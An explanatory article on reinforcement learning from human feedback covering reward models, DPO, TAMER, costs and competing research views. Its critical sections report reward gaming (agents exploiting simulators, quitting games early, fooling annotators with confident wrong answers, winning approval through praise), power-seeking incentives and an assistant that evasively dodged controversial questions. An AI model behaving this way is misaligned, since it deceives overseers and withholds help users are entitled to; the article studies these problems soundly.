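# Benefits and costs of human feedback in reinforcement learning

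## How human judgements become a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts to earn higher scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's judgements rather than a formula that a programmer wrote in advance. Researchers first tried this on simulated robots and video games. It became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and said it had trained it using RLHF. Developers of leading language models still use RLHF, now as one of several training stages, alongside rewards from automatic checks such as unit tests on code.

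Supporters say human feedback reduces the number of trials needed, improves behaviour and produces goals that people can understand. Critics reply that human judgements are inconsistent and biased, and that collecting enough of them costs too much. Much of the disagreement depends on how the training works and what each side is counting.

### Learning from reward

CartPole, a standard textbook task, contains all the basic parts of reinforcement learning. A cart runs along a short track with a pole hinged upright on it, and a program, the *agent*, has to keep the pole from falling. At every step, the agent reads the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed, then takes an *action* by pushing the cart left or right. The rule that picks the push is the *policy*. In the version in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the agent earns a *reward*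 of 1 for every step on which the pole leans no more than 12 degrees and the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre. Once either passes its limit, the *trial* (or episode) ends and a new one begins.

At first the policy is close to random and the pole drops almost at once, but some trials last a little longer than others by luck. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its choices, so that the pushes from the better trials become more likely. After enough trials the pole stays up. Formally, training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over a trial, often with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody tells the agent how to balance a pole, so the *reward function*, the rule that assigns the 1s, is the only description of the task.

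### Easy to judge, hard to specify

The reward function for CartPole fits on one line because two measurements are enough to tell whether a trial is going well. Most of what people want from machines is harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled human feedback up to modern neural networks, gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear which function.

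Their best-known demonstration is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. Anyone watching a clip can tell whether the robot did a backflip and how good it was, but a reward function has to express this as arithmetic on positions, speeds and motor commands. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, prints a reward function that took two hours to write. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the robot's height, how hard its joints are working and its backward drift, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. Nothing in it refers to landing. The robot did learn to flip from this function, but the post calls the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from human feedback. That judgement is weak evidence about quality, because the researchers who made it had also invented the method and supplied the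 feedback. The two hours of work and the odd weights are better evidence of how awkward it is to translate a backflip into arithmetic.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes worse outcomes than clumsy flips: agents that accumulated intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points, and agents that exploited flaws in the simulator. If the designer rewards only final success, a random policy may almost never achieve it and so has nothing to learn from. The designer can add smaller rewards as hints along the way, but the agent may then learn to collect those rewards instead of reaching the goal.

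### What the annotator has to do

Human feedback replaces the formula with a person's judgements. A person who rates, compares or corrects behaviour for training is an *annotator*, and one recorded judgement is a *label*. Labels come in several forms with quite different requirements.

In the oldest form of feedback, the approval signal, an annotator watches the agent and marks its behaviour "good" or "bad", or gives it a number. Even this simple signal has to be interpreted, and two systems, TAMER (2009) and COACH (2017), do so differently. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, TAMER treats the signal as an estimate of how good an action is in the long run, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. COACH treats it as an estimate of how much better the action is than what the agent currently tends to do. COACH's interpretation suits a trainer who praises a puppy's first clumsy attempt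 to sit but takes sitting for granted a month later. Giving approval signals takes little skill, though a live trainer has to keep watching the agent. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers collect the same kind of label from users.

In a comparison, the annotator sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The annotator could choose a clip, call the two equal, or call them impossible to compare, and the average response took three to five seconds. With text, the annotator reads two answers to the same request and often marks how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Training often uses only which answer the annotator preferred and ignores the strength of the preference.

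Comparisons are popular mainly because annotators only have to recognise better behaviour, not produce it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Christiano and colleagues found that people also gave consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent absolute scores. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better than scores even when the researchers replaced the human with a program that made no mistakes, probably because the size of the true rewards varied so much that predicting them was hard. On Atari video games, neither format was consistently better.

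Demonstrations require the most skill because the annotator performs the task. The agent may copy the demonstration directly, or an algorithm may try to infer a reward function that would explain it. Kaufmann and colleagues list several problems with inferring a reward function: many reward functions fit the same demonstration, the agent struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. For example, a fast driver may still want a cautious self-driving car. Corrections require less skill. The annotator changes what the agent did, by moving a robot's arm or editing a sentence, and so has to recognize an improvement but not perform the whole task. Developers can also combine these forms of feedback. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes a way to teach Hopper to backflip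 from one video plus human ratings.

Written comments let the annotator explain what is wrong and why. They carry the most information per label, but someone has to convert them into something an algorithm can optimise, and Lambert notes that the richer signal is more complicated to collect.

### From comparisons to a policy

Comparisons became the usual choice, and the standard pipeline for language models is based on them. It also needs a model that already answers requests tolerably well, since annotators learn little from comparing two rambling answers. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern, reached that level by imitating roughly 10,000 example answers, mostly written by people. By Lambert's account, its developers then collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts (the requests users type) and ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000.

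**Collecting comparisons.** For each prompt, annotators choose between two or more answers, preferably from the model in training or a closely related one, because different models write differently. Liu and colleagues reproduce an example from a public dataset in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not whether the user chose the second answer because it was correct, cautious or longer.

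**Fitting the reward model.** The next step is to train a second model to predict such choices. Developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which would normally predict the next word, with one that outputs a single score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)$$

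The left side is the probability $P$ that an annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given the prompt $x$; the symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to". The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is about 2.718, converts any number $z$ into a number between 0 and 1.

If the first answer scores 1.0 and the second 0.0, the probability that the annotator chooses the first is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. Scores of 5.0 and 4.0 give the same 73%, because only the gap matters. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. A reward model's score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

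Training then looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of labels, $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all labels, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If the first answer scores 1.0 and the second scores 0.0, an annotator who chose the first adds a loss of 0.31. An annotator who chose the second adds a loss of 1.31, which leads the training algorithm to correct the scores more strongly. If 73 out of 100 annotators choose the first answer, the loss on that pair is lowest when the gap between the scores is about 1.0. A split among annotators therefore produces a small gap, and so does a weak preference that everyone shares,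 if it makes their choices equally variable.

For robots and games the arithmetic is the same, except that a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. Because people sometimes press the wrong button, Christiano and colleagues assumed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never rises above 95%, however large the gap between the two clips' scores.

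**Training the policy.** In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One prompt with one complete answer is a whole trial, and the reward arrives once, at the end. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

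where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible answers to prompt $x$, and $\rho$ is the collection of prompts. The two $\mathbb{E}$ terms are averages, over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this step. The second half of the formula is the *KL penalty*. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference:

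$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If the new policy makes an answer ten times as likely as the reference did, that answer contributes log 10, or about 2.3. The coefficient $\beta$ scales this penalty, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the answer's score falls by 0.23.

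The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers. Its scores are unreliable far from that range, and a policy trained to maximise them can over-optimise, so that the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The 2017 robots started from random behaviour, so there was no reason to keep them close to it. Christiano and colleagues instead collected new comparisons throughout training. When they gathered all the labels at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely.

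The choice of $\beta$ has a less obvious effect. The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the two earlier answers, with scores of 1.0 and 0.0, are the only possible ones and the reference policy gives each of them 50%. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy writes the first answer 73% of the time, which is also how often annotators prefer it. At $\beta = 0.1$ it writes the first answer more than 99.99% of the time, even though about a quarter of annotators prefer the second.

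Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, uses that exact solution to skip the separate reward model. Rearranging the equation expresses an answer's score in terms of the best policy: the score equals $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the earlier loss, with a score $s_\theta$ computed from the policy $\pi_\theta$ itself in the place of the reward model's score, so that $\theta$ now stands for the policy's parameters:

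$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Training on this loss uses the stored labels directly to raise the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and in DPO's basic form the policy doesn't have to write new answers during training. This makes DPO much simpler to run and means it needs much less compute. But the policy then learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models. Many developers use DPO, although Lambert reports that it did slightly worse than full reinforcement learning in several comparisons.

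### Trials, labels, hours, money and quality

The backflip also shows why a claim that human feedback is "efficient" should specify what is being counted. The backflip took about 900 labels and less than an hour of a person's time, while OpenAI reports that the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The post describes this as promising *sample efficiency*, and the samples it counts are labels. The small number of labels does not show that human feedback reduced the number of trials. The reward model reduced the share of that experience that a person had to look at. Across their experiments, Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. This is an excellent trade-off in a simulator, where simulated hours pass quickly, but on a physical robot the 70 hours might well be a greater burden than the labelling.

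The human time required also depends on how long each label takes. Nine hundred labels fit into an hour only because each pair of clips takes about four seconds to judge. Comparing two long answers about tax law could take many minutes. A method that halves the number of labels by asking harder questions may therefore save no time.

The financial cost of human feedback includes both labour and computing. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for one Atari game took roughly five hours of work, which would cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for a day of computing. Because the two costs were so close, they argued that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. Feedback for language models can cost far more. Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a company that supplies comparisons is worth about 500,000 dollars.

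Final quality is the hardest of these to measure, because training is designed to raise the reward model's score, so that score cannot be used to judge the result. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues hid the real game score from the agent and used it afterwards to check what the agent had learned. The backflip had no such score, so the only test was for people to watch the robot and judge its performance.

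## Three views on what human feedback is worth

Researchers who agree on how human feedback works still disagree about whether it is worth collecting. Some expect its benefits to exceed its cost, while others consider people's judgements the weakest part of the method. A third group wants developers to collect far fewer labels and take most of the reward from other sources. These groups overlap. For example, the researchers who made the best-known case for replacing human labels had earlier trained chatbots on them.

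### The case that feedback repays its cost

An agent that learns by trial and error has to fail many times, and outside a simulator each failure costs something. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give the example of a self-driving car, which should not learn to drive by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. People already know a lot about driving, but the usual way to pass such knowledge to a machine was to write a program, which takes a long time and which most people cannot do. Knox and Stone built TAMER so that a person, whom they call the trainer, could pass it on through approval signals instead. They expected four benefits:

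1. The agent needs fewer trials to learn a good policy.
2. It can learn without a coded reward function.
3. People without technical training can teach it the policy they prefer, and can change their minds later.
4. It can learn in more complex domains than an agent learning on its own could manage.

Their own experiments, on Tetris and a simulated car, did not address the last of these.

Human feedback might let an agent learn from fewer trials because it makes *credit assignment* easier. This is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve the credit or blame for a reward. Suppose an agent plays a game of forty moves and learns only at the end that it has lost. Any of the moves may have been the mistake, and the agent may have to play many more games to find out which. A trainer who knows the game can foresee where a bad move leads and disapprove within a second or so. She has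 already considered the long-term effects, so the agent does not have to discover them. Each signal is a label on a recent action, and learning to predict labels from examples is *supervised learning*, which is usually much easier than reinforcement learning.

The difference shows in how the two kinds of agent choose an action $a$ in a situation $s$:

$$a_{\text{RL}} = \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s, a\big], \qquad a_{\text{TAMER}} = \arg\max_a\; \hat{H}(s,a)$$

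The ordinary agent on the left has to estimate the sum of all future rewards $r$, discounted by $\gamma$. The TAMER agent on the right picks the action with the highest $\hat{H}(s,a)$, its prediction of how the trainer will react, without summing over the future. The agent makes the same choices even if the prediction is wrong about how strongly the trainer approves, as long as it ranks the available actions in the same order as the trainer would.

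A small credit-assignment problem remains because people take time to react, though choosing among a few recent actions is far easier than searching a whole trial. In Knox and Stone's car task, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for a trainer to label single actions. They divided each signal among recent actions according to the probability that the trainer meant each one, assuming that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

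The trainer also directs the agent's experiments. If she keeps disapproving of an action, the agent eventually predicts less approval for it than for some alternative, and tries the alternative. This works less well if there is a good action the trainer does not know about.

The argument assumes an attentive trainer who can foresee consequences. Knox and Stone acknowledge that TAMER might need changes for tasks where part of the behaviour is hidden or the results arrive late. They also suspect that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same action earns less approval later. The agent therefore has to keep updating its predictions.

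Supporters also argue that judging is easier than demonstrating. Knox and Stone mention a group of robots with too many moving parts for one person to control, and a simulated helicopter that only an expert can fly. A spectator who couldn't control either can still tell whether it performed well. Approval can also work where advice fails, because people often know that something went badly without knowing why.

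In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since judging the answer may be as hard as finding it, though they expect judging to be easier if the user also asks for an explanation. They also assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, because most people manage to learn what others want, and machine learning has mastered other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labels. Both assumptions are plausible, but Leike and colleagues say that success is not guaranteed.

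Leike and colleagues disagree with Knox and Stone about who should handle credit assignment. They would rather have people judge outcomes and let reinforcement learning work out which actions led to them. A trainer who marks individual actions must already know roughly how to do the task, which makes it hard for the agent to become much better than the trainer. Leike and colleagues want to allow for surprises like "Move 37", played by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended and which changed the course of the game. A trainer giving approval move by move would probably have marked it as a mistake. But an agent that has to assign credit by itself needs many trials, so two of the promised benefits, fewer trials and performance beyond the trainer's ability, are in conflict.

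Leike and colleagues also argue that a separate reward model makes a system easier to understand, because it separates the agent's goal from how the agent pursues it. If a robot misbehaves, its developers can ask whether the reward model rewarded the wrong behavior or the policy was bad at earning reward. This only helps if someone can understand the reward model, which, like the policy, is usually a neural network.

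Kaufmann and colleagues add that human feedback lets people revise the goal during training. Annotators can react to what the agent does, whereas the designer of a coded reward has to anticipate what it will encourage. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Retzlaff and colleagues (2024), takes the broadest position, that reinforcement learning is fundamentally a process involving people, even if the finished agent works alone. This is hard to dispute, since someone always has to decide what the agent is for, but it does not determine how many labels people should supply.

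### The case that the feedback is the weak point

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) agree that RLHF lets people communicate goals without writing a reward function, that it can reduce the exploitation of badly written rewards, and that judging can be easier than demonstrating. But they also list 23 problems and classify each as *tractable* or *fundamental*. A problem is tractable if developers could reasonably address it with better methods while still using RLHF. It is fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF, so developers must either avoid RLHF or compensate with other safeguards.

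| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative annotators; harmful opinions; sabotage; careless mistakes; missing information; skewed choice of examples | Work too hard for people to judge; people whom a model can mislead; cost against quality; detail against speed |
| Reward model | Difficult and expensive evaluation | One person's values do not fit a reward function; one function cannot represent a diverse society; wrong lessons from correct labels; over-optimisation |
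| Policy | Difficult training; weakness against hostile inputs; biases from the starting model; loss of variety | Failure in new situations despite correct rewards; incentives to seek power |
| Reward model and policy together | Shifts in the data during joint training; deciding how often to collect fresh labels | None listed |

Careless mistakes count as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks reduce them. Missing information is also tractable. An annotator watching a flat video may not be able to tell whether a robot's hand is touching an object or hovering in front of it, but a second camera would help. But no change in working conditions would enable people to judge work that is beyond human understanding.

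The most serious objection is that annotators reward answers that look good to them, which may not be the answers that help people. A confident wrong answer, for example, can look better than a hesitant correct one. Collecting more labels would average out random mistakes but not these, because training makes high-scoring answers more common and so favours whatever answers fool annotators most reliably. The people who test the finished policy are likely to be fooled in the same way. Casper and colleagues conclude that many failures of RLHF will tend to be ones that people struggle to notice.

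Another fundamental problem is that quick labels lose information. In their example, an annotator always values option A at 1. She values option B at 10 when she recognises its merits, which is 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. On average she values B at 4, four times as much as A, yet she prefers A in 60% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model would therefore score A about 0.41 higher than B, and more comparisons would only reduce the uncertainty in that ranking. Numerical ratings would preserve the size of the difference, but they take more thought and are less consistent.

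Casper and colleagues say the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. The word "fundamental" can also mislead, because several of the problems under that heading affect any trained system. No finite set of examples covers every situation in which people will use a model, whether the labels come from people or from machines. Casper and colleagues also say that conflict between people's values is a problem for AI alignment as a whole. The strongest objections to human feedback in particular are the problems that another signal might handle better, such as evaluating work that people cannot judge. An automatic test of a program is not affected by a confident tone, though a bad program may still pass it.

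They do not want developers to give up RLHF, and they expect it to keep playing a major role. They advise developers to combine it with other safeguards that fail in different ways, and to disclose how they chose annotators, what kind of feedback they collected and how they handled disagreement.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers must first ask whether annotators' labels are preferences at all, since no method of combining labels can recover an opinion that nobody held. Standard training assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many labels reveals the true signal. Researchers who worry about minorities have mostly questioned how developers combine the labels.

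They draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They also form opinions on the spot, so that a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types, each of which calls for a different response:

- A non-attitude comes from an annotator who has no preference and answers because the task requires an answer. Developers should exclude such labels or give them less weight.
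- A constructed preference is one that the annotator forms during the task from whatever happens to stand out. It carries some information, but developers should interpret it cautiously and improve the question.
- A measurement artefact reflects a fault in the process, such as confusing instructions or a misread answer. Developers should repair the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's real values or tastes. Developers should train on it, and methods for representing disagreement make sense here.

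A better statistical model of noise may not be enough to cope with all four, because different causes can produce the same choices. Suppose an annotator chooses answer A over answer B in 75% of repeated comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a score gap of about 1.1, which is reasonable if she mildly prefers A. But she would also choose A 75% of the time if she had no preference, always picked the answer on the left, and saw A on the left in 75% of the comparisons. A developer cannot tell the two cases apart from the percentage alone and would have to vary the order or repeat the question, which costs money. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that checks on a small sample would already help.

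The problem matters most for judgements about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral, but it also arises with trivial material. In one dataset, more than half of the inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues classified came from exchanges, such as simple greetings, that gave annotators no real basis for a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They have the same doubts about the written principles and AI judges that some developers use instead of annotators, because those also rest on the assumption that a human rating measures something stable.

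### The case for rationing human labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic ask whether thousands of quick judgements are a sensible use of people's time. They wrote roughly ten principles and used a model to judge answers against them, so that AI feedback replaced human labels about harm.

They wanted people to provide a little careful supervision instead of a lot of hurried supervision, especially as AI systems match or exceed human ability at more tasks. They also wanted to fix their earlier assistant, which often dodged controversial questions because annotators had rewarded evasive answers. Finally, they wanted developers to be able to change the aim of training faster, by rewriting a principle instead of collecting new labels.

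Bai and colleagues' remaining motive was transparency. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and even if a company publishes them, nobody can read them all and summarise what they jointly reward, whereas anyone can read ten principles. Bai and colleagues add that developers cannot avoid choosing principles, because a system trained on labels also has them, even if they are hidden or implicit. This is a good argument that written principles show what developers ask for, but a weaker one that they show what the policy learns, because a reader still does not know how the judging model interprets words such as "harmful".

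Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness and said their long-term aim was to make human supervision more effective, not to remove it. They also point out that in ordinary RLHF a model already supplies the policy's reward, so their method automates one more step of a partly automated process. They acknowledge that further automation may obscure how a system makes decisions. Their method also works only if the supervising model keeps pace with the model it supervises and remains aligned with people's intentions. Casper and colleagues argue that AI feedback cannot be a complete solution because someone must first ensure that the supervising model is aligned.

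A model that replaces the annotator still rates answers by how good they seem on reading. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to this kind of judgement, whether a person or a model makes it. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They call the usual form of human feedback "prejudgement", because an expert evaluates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. In one of their examples, an expert reads a cake recipe and predicts whether the cake will be good, when someone could bake the cake and eat it instead.

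Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement usually limits an agent's performance, since the agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They want *grounded* rewards, which come from an action's effects on the world. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a system for designing materials from measurements of strength. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting consequences, such as how a cake tasted or how bad a headache was.

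Silver and Sutton note that RLHF does not need a *value function*, the agent's own estimate of future reward, because the human expert's judgement takes its place. Knox and Stone made the same observation but saw it as an advantage, since the trainer has already done the hard work of estimating future reward. Silver and Sutton see it as a drawback because the agent is limited by the trainer's foresight.

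The ceiling argument is strongest when people approve or reject single actions. It is weaker when they judge results, because people can often recognise good work that they could not have produced, as with the backflip. The limit is then what people can recognise, which may be well above what they can do. Silver and Sutton's objection applies again when work is too hard for people to judge, which Casper and colleagues call a fundamental problem.

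Silver and Sutton do leave a role for human feedback. A user states a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The agent learns from that reward, and the user occasionally reports how satisfied she is, which adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton describe this in words. In symbols, it amounts to two searches, one inside the other:

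$$\pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(o_t, g)\Big], \qquad \phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[u]$$

Here $o_t$ is the set of measurements at time $t$, $g$ is the user's goal, and $r_\phi$ is the reward function with parameters $\phi$. The search on the left finds the policy $\pi_\phi$ that earns the most reward, and it can use months of measurements without any human reports. The search on the right looks for the reward function whose policy gives the highest user satisfaction $u$, using a small number of human reports.

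Satisfaction is still the top-level goal in this arrangement, so an agent can still win approval without benefiting the person. It might find, for example, that praise raises satisfaction more easily than exercise does. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct such faults gradually, much as they change a target when they see colleagues gaming it, but they admit that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. They also accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents work alone for long periods, and that moving away from human data may make future systems harder to interpret.

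Both men now have companies built on this idea. Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, is valued at $5 billion and hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

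### Where the views agree and where they part

Much of the dispute is about where to spend people's time, and the positions on this are quite easy to combine. Knox and Stone hoped to use human approval early in training and rewards from the environment for fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues had people judge helpfulness and a model judge harm. Leike and colleagues wanted agents trained on easier tasks to help people evaluate harder ones, an approach closely related to AI feedback. A developer could use human labels to get a system started, distrust them on contested moral questions, and switch to automatic checks wherever good ones exist, without contradicting anyone's main argument.

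Other disagreements are about facts, or about what a label means, and dividing up the work does not settle them:

- Does human feedback reduce the number of trials, or only the number that a person has to watch? Knox and Stone predict fewer trials because the trainer assigns the credit. That reason disappears if people judge only outcomes, as Leike and colleagues recommend.
- Are the resulting policies better, and can they surpass the people who judged them? Supporters expect this wherever judging is easier than doing. Casper and colleagues expect some of the apparent improvement to be skill at winning approval, and Silver and Sutton expect progress to stop at the limits of human judgement.
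- What makes a system's goals understandable? Leike and colleagues propose a separate reward model, and Bai and colleagues propose a short list of written principles. Silver and Sutton are willing to give up some interpretability in exchange for ability.
- When annotators disagree, what should a developer conclude? The usual reward model treats disagreement as noise. Casper and colleagues say it may reflect real differences in values, while Ghafouri and colleagues warn that some of the annotators may have had no preference.
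- Can developers correct annotators' biases? Casper and colleagues call biased opinions tractable, because developers can select and train annotators better. They call it fundamental that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and better recruitment would not change that.
- Is the money well spent? Knox and Stone's trainer needs no technical skill, which ought to keep labour cheap. Casper and colleagues see an unavoidable trade-off between cost and quality, and Bai and colleagues would pay for fewer and more careful human contributions.
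- What should happen when people cannot check the work? Leike and colleagues would give the judges AI assistants, whereas Silver and Sutton would measure the consequences. Measurement can be slow, as with a new drug that needs real-world trials, and someone still has to decide which consequences matter.

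## Does human feedback reduce trials, labels and human time?

Human feedback reduces the number of trials an agent needs when a person judges or corrects single actions as the agent works. When people compare clips or finished answers, feedback mostly saves their time, and the agent usually needs about as many trials as it would with a coded reward. Newer algorithms need fewer labels, but the largest reduction reported so far comes from an experiment without human annotators.

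### Training an agent one action at a time

In Knox and Stone's experiments with TAMER, the trainer pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent repeats a short loop at every step:

1. It reads the signal that the trainer has given since the last step, if there is one.
2. It compares that signal with the approval it had predicted for its last action, and adjusts its predictions to shrink the error.
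3. It describes each action now available by a set of numbers, called *features*.
4. It predicts the approval for each action from these features and takes the action with the highest prediction.

If the trainer is silent, the agent skips the adjustment, because she may be distracted or may have stopped because she is satisfied.

In the 2009 experiments, the prediction was a weighted sum of the features, $\hat{H}(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$, and the adjustment was

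$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w\cdot f)\,f$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, $f$ is the features of the last action, $h$ is the trainer's signal and $\alpha$ is a small step size. In fast tasks, $f$ is instead a blend of the features of several recent actions, weighted by how much credit each one gets.

Suppose a Tetris agent has only two features, the number of lines a placement completes and the number of holes it creates. All weights start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The agent drops a piece that leaves two holes, and the trainer presses the disapproval key, which gives a signal of −1. The agent had predicted 0, so the weight on holes changes by 0.1 × −1 × 2, or −0.2. The agent now predicts disapproval for placements that create holes, even on boards it has never seen, so a few labels can change a lot of its behaviour.

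Nine people each trained two Tetris agents with feedback for practice, then a third whose results were counted. By their third game, these final agents cleared about 66 lines a game. When Knox and Stone tried Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it cleared only about 30 lines a game after hundreds of games.

*Policy search* methods, which try out whole policies and keep the ones that score well, started more slowly but reached much higher scores. One of them, a genetic algorithm, learned nothing in its first 500 games but cleared 586,103 lines a game by game 3,000. Another learned nothing in its first 100 games but reached 348,895 lines by game 5,000. These figures come from other researchers' publications, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is several thousandfold, which leaves little doubt that policy search ended up playing better. Most of the human trainers stopped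 giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent any further.

The number of games also doesn't measure how much feedback the trainer gave in each one. On a standard board ten columns wide, clearing 66 lines takes about 165 pieces, and the trainer can react to every piece, so three games can contain hundreds of labels.

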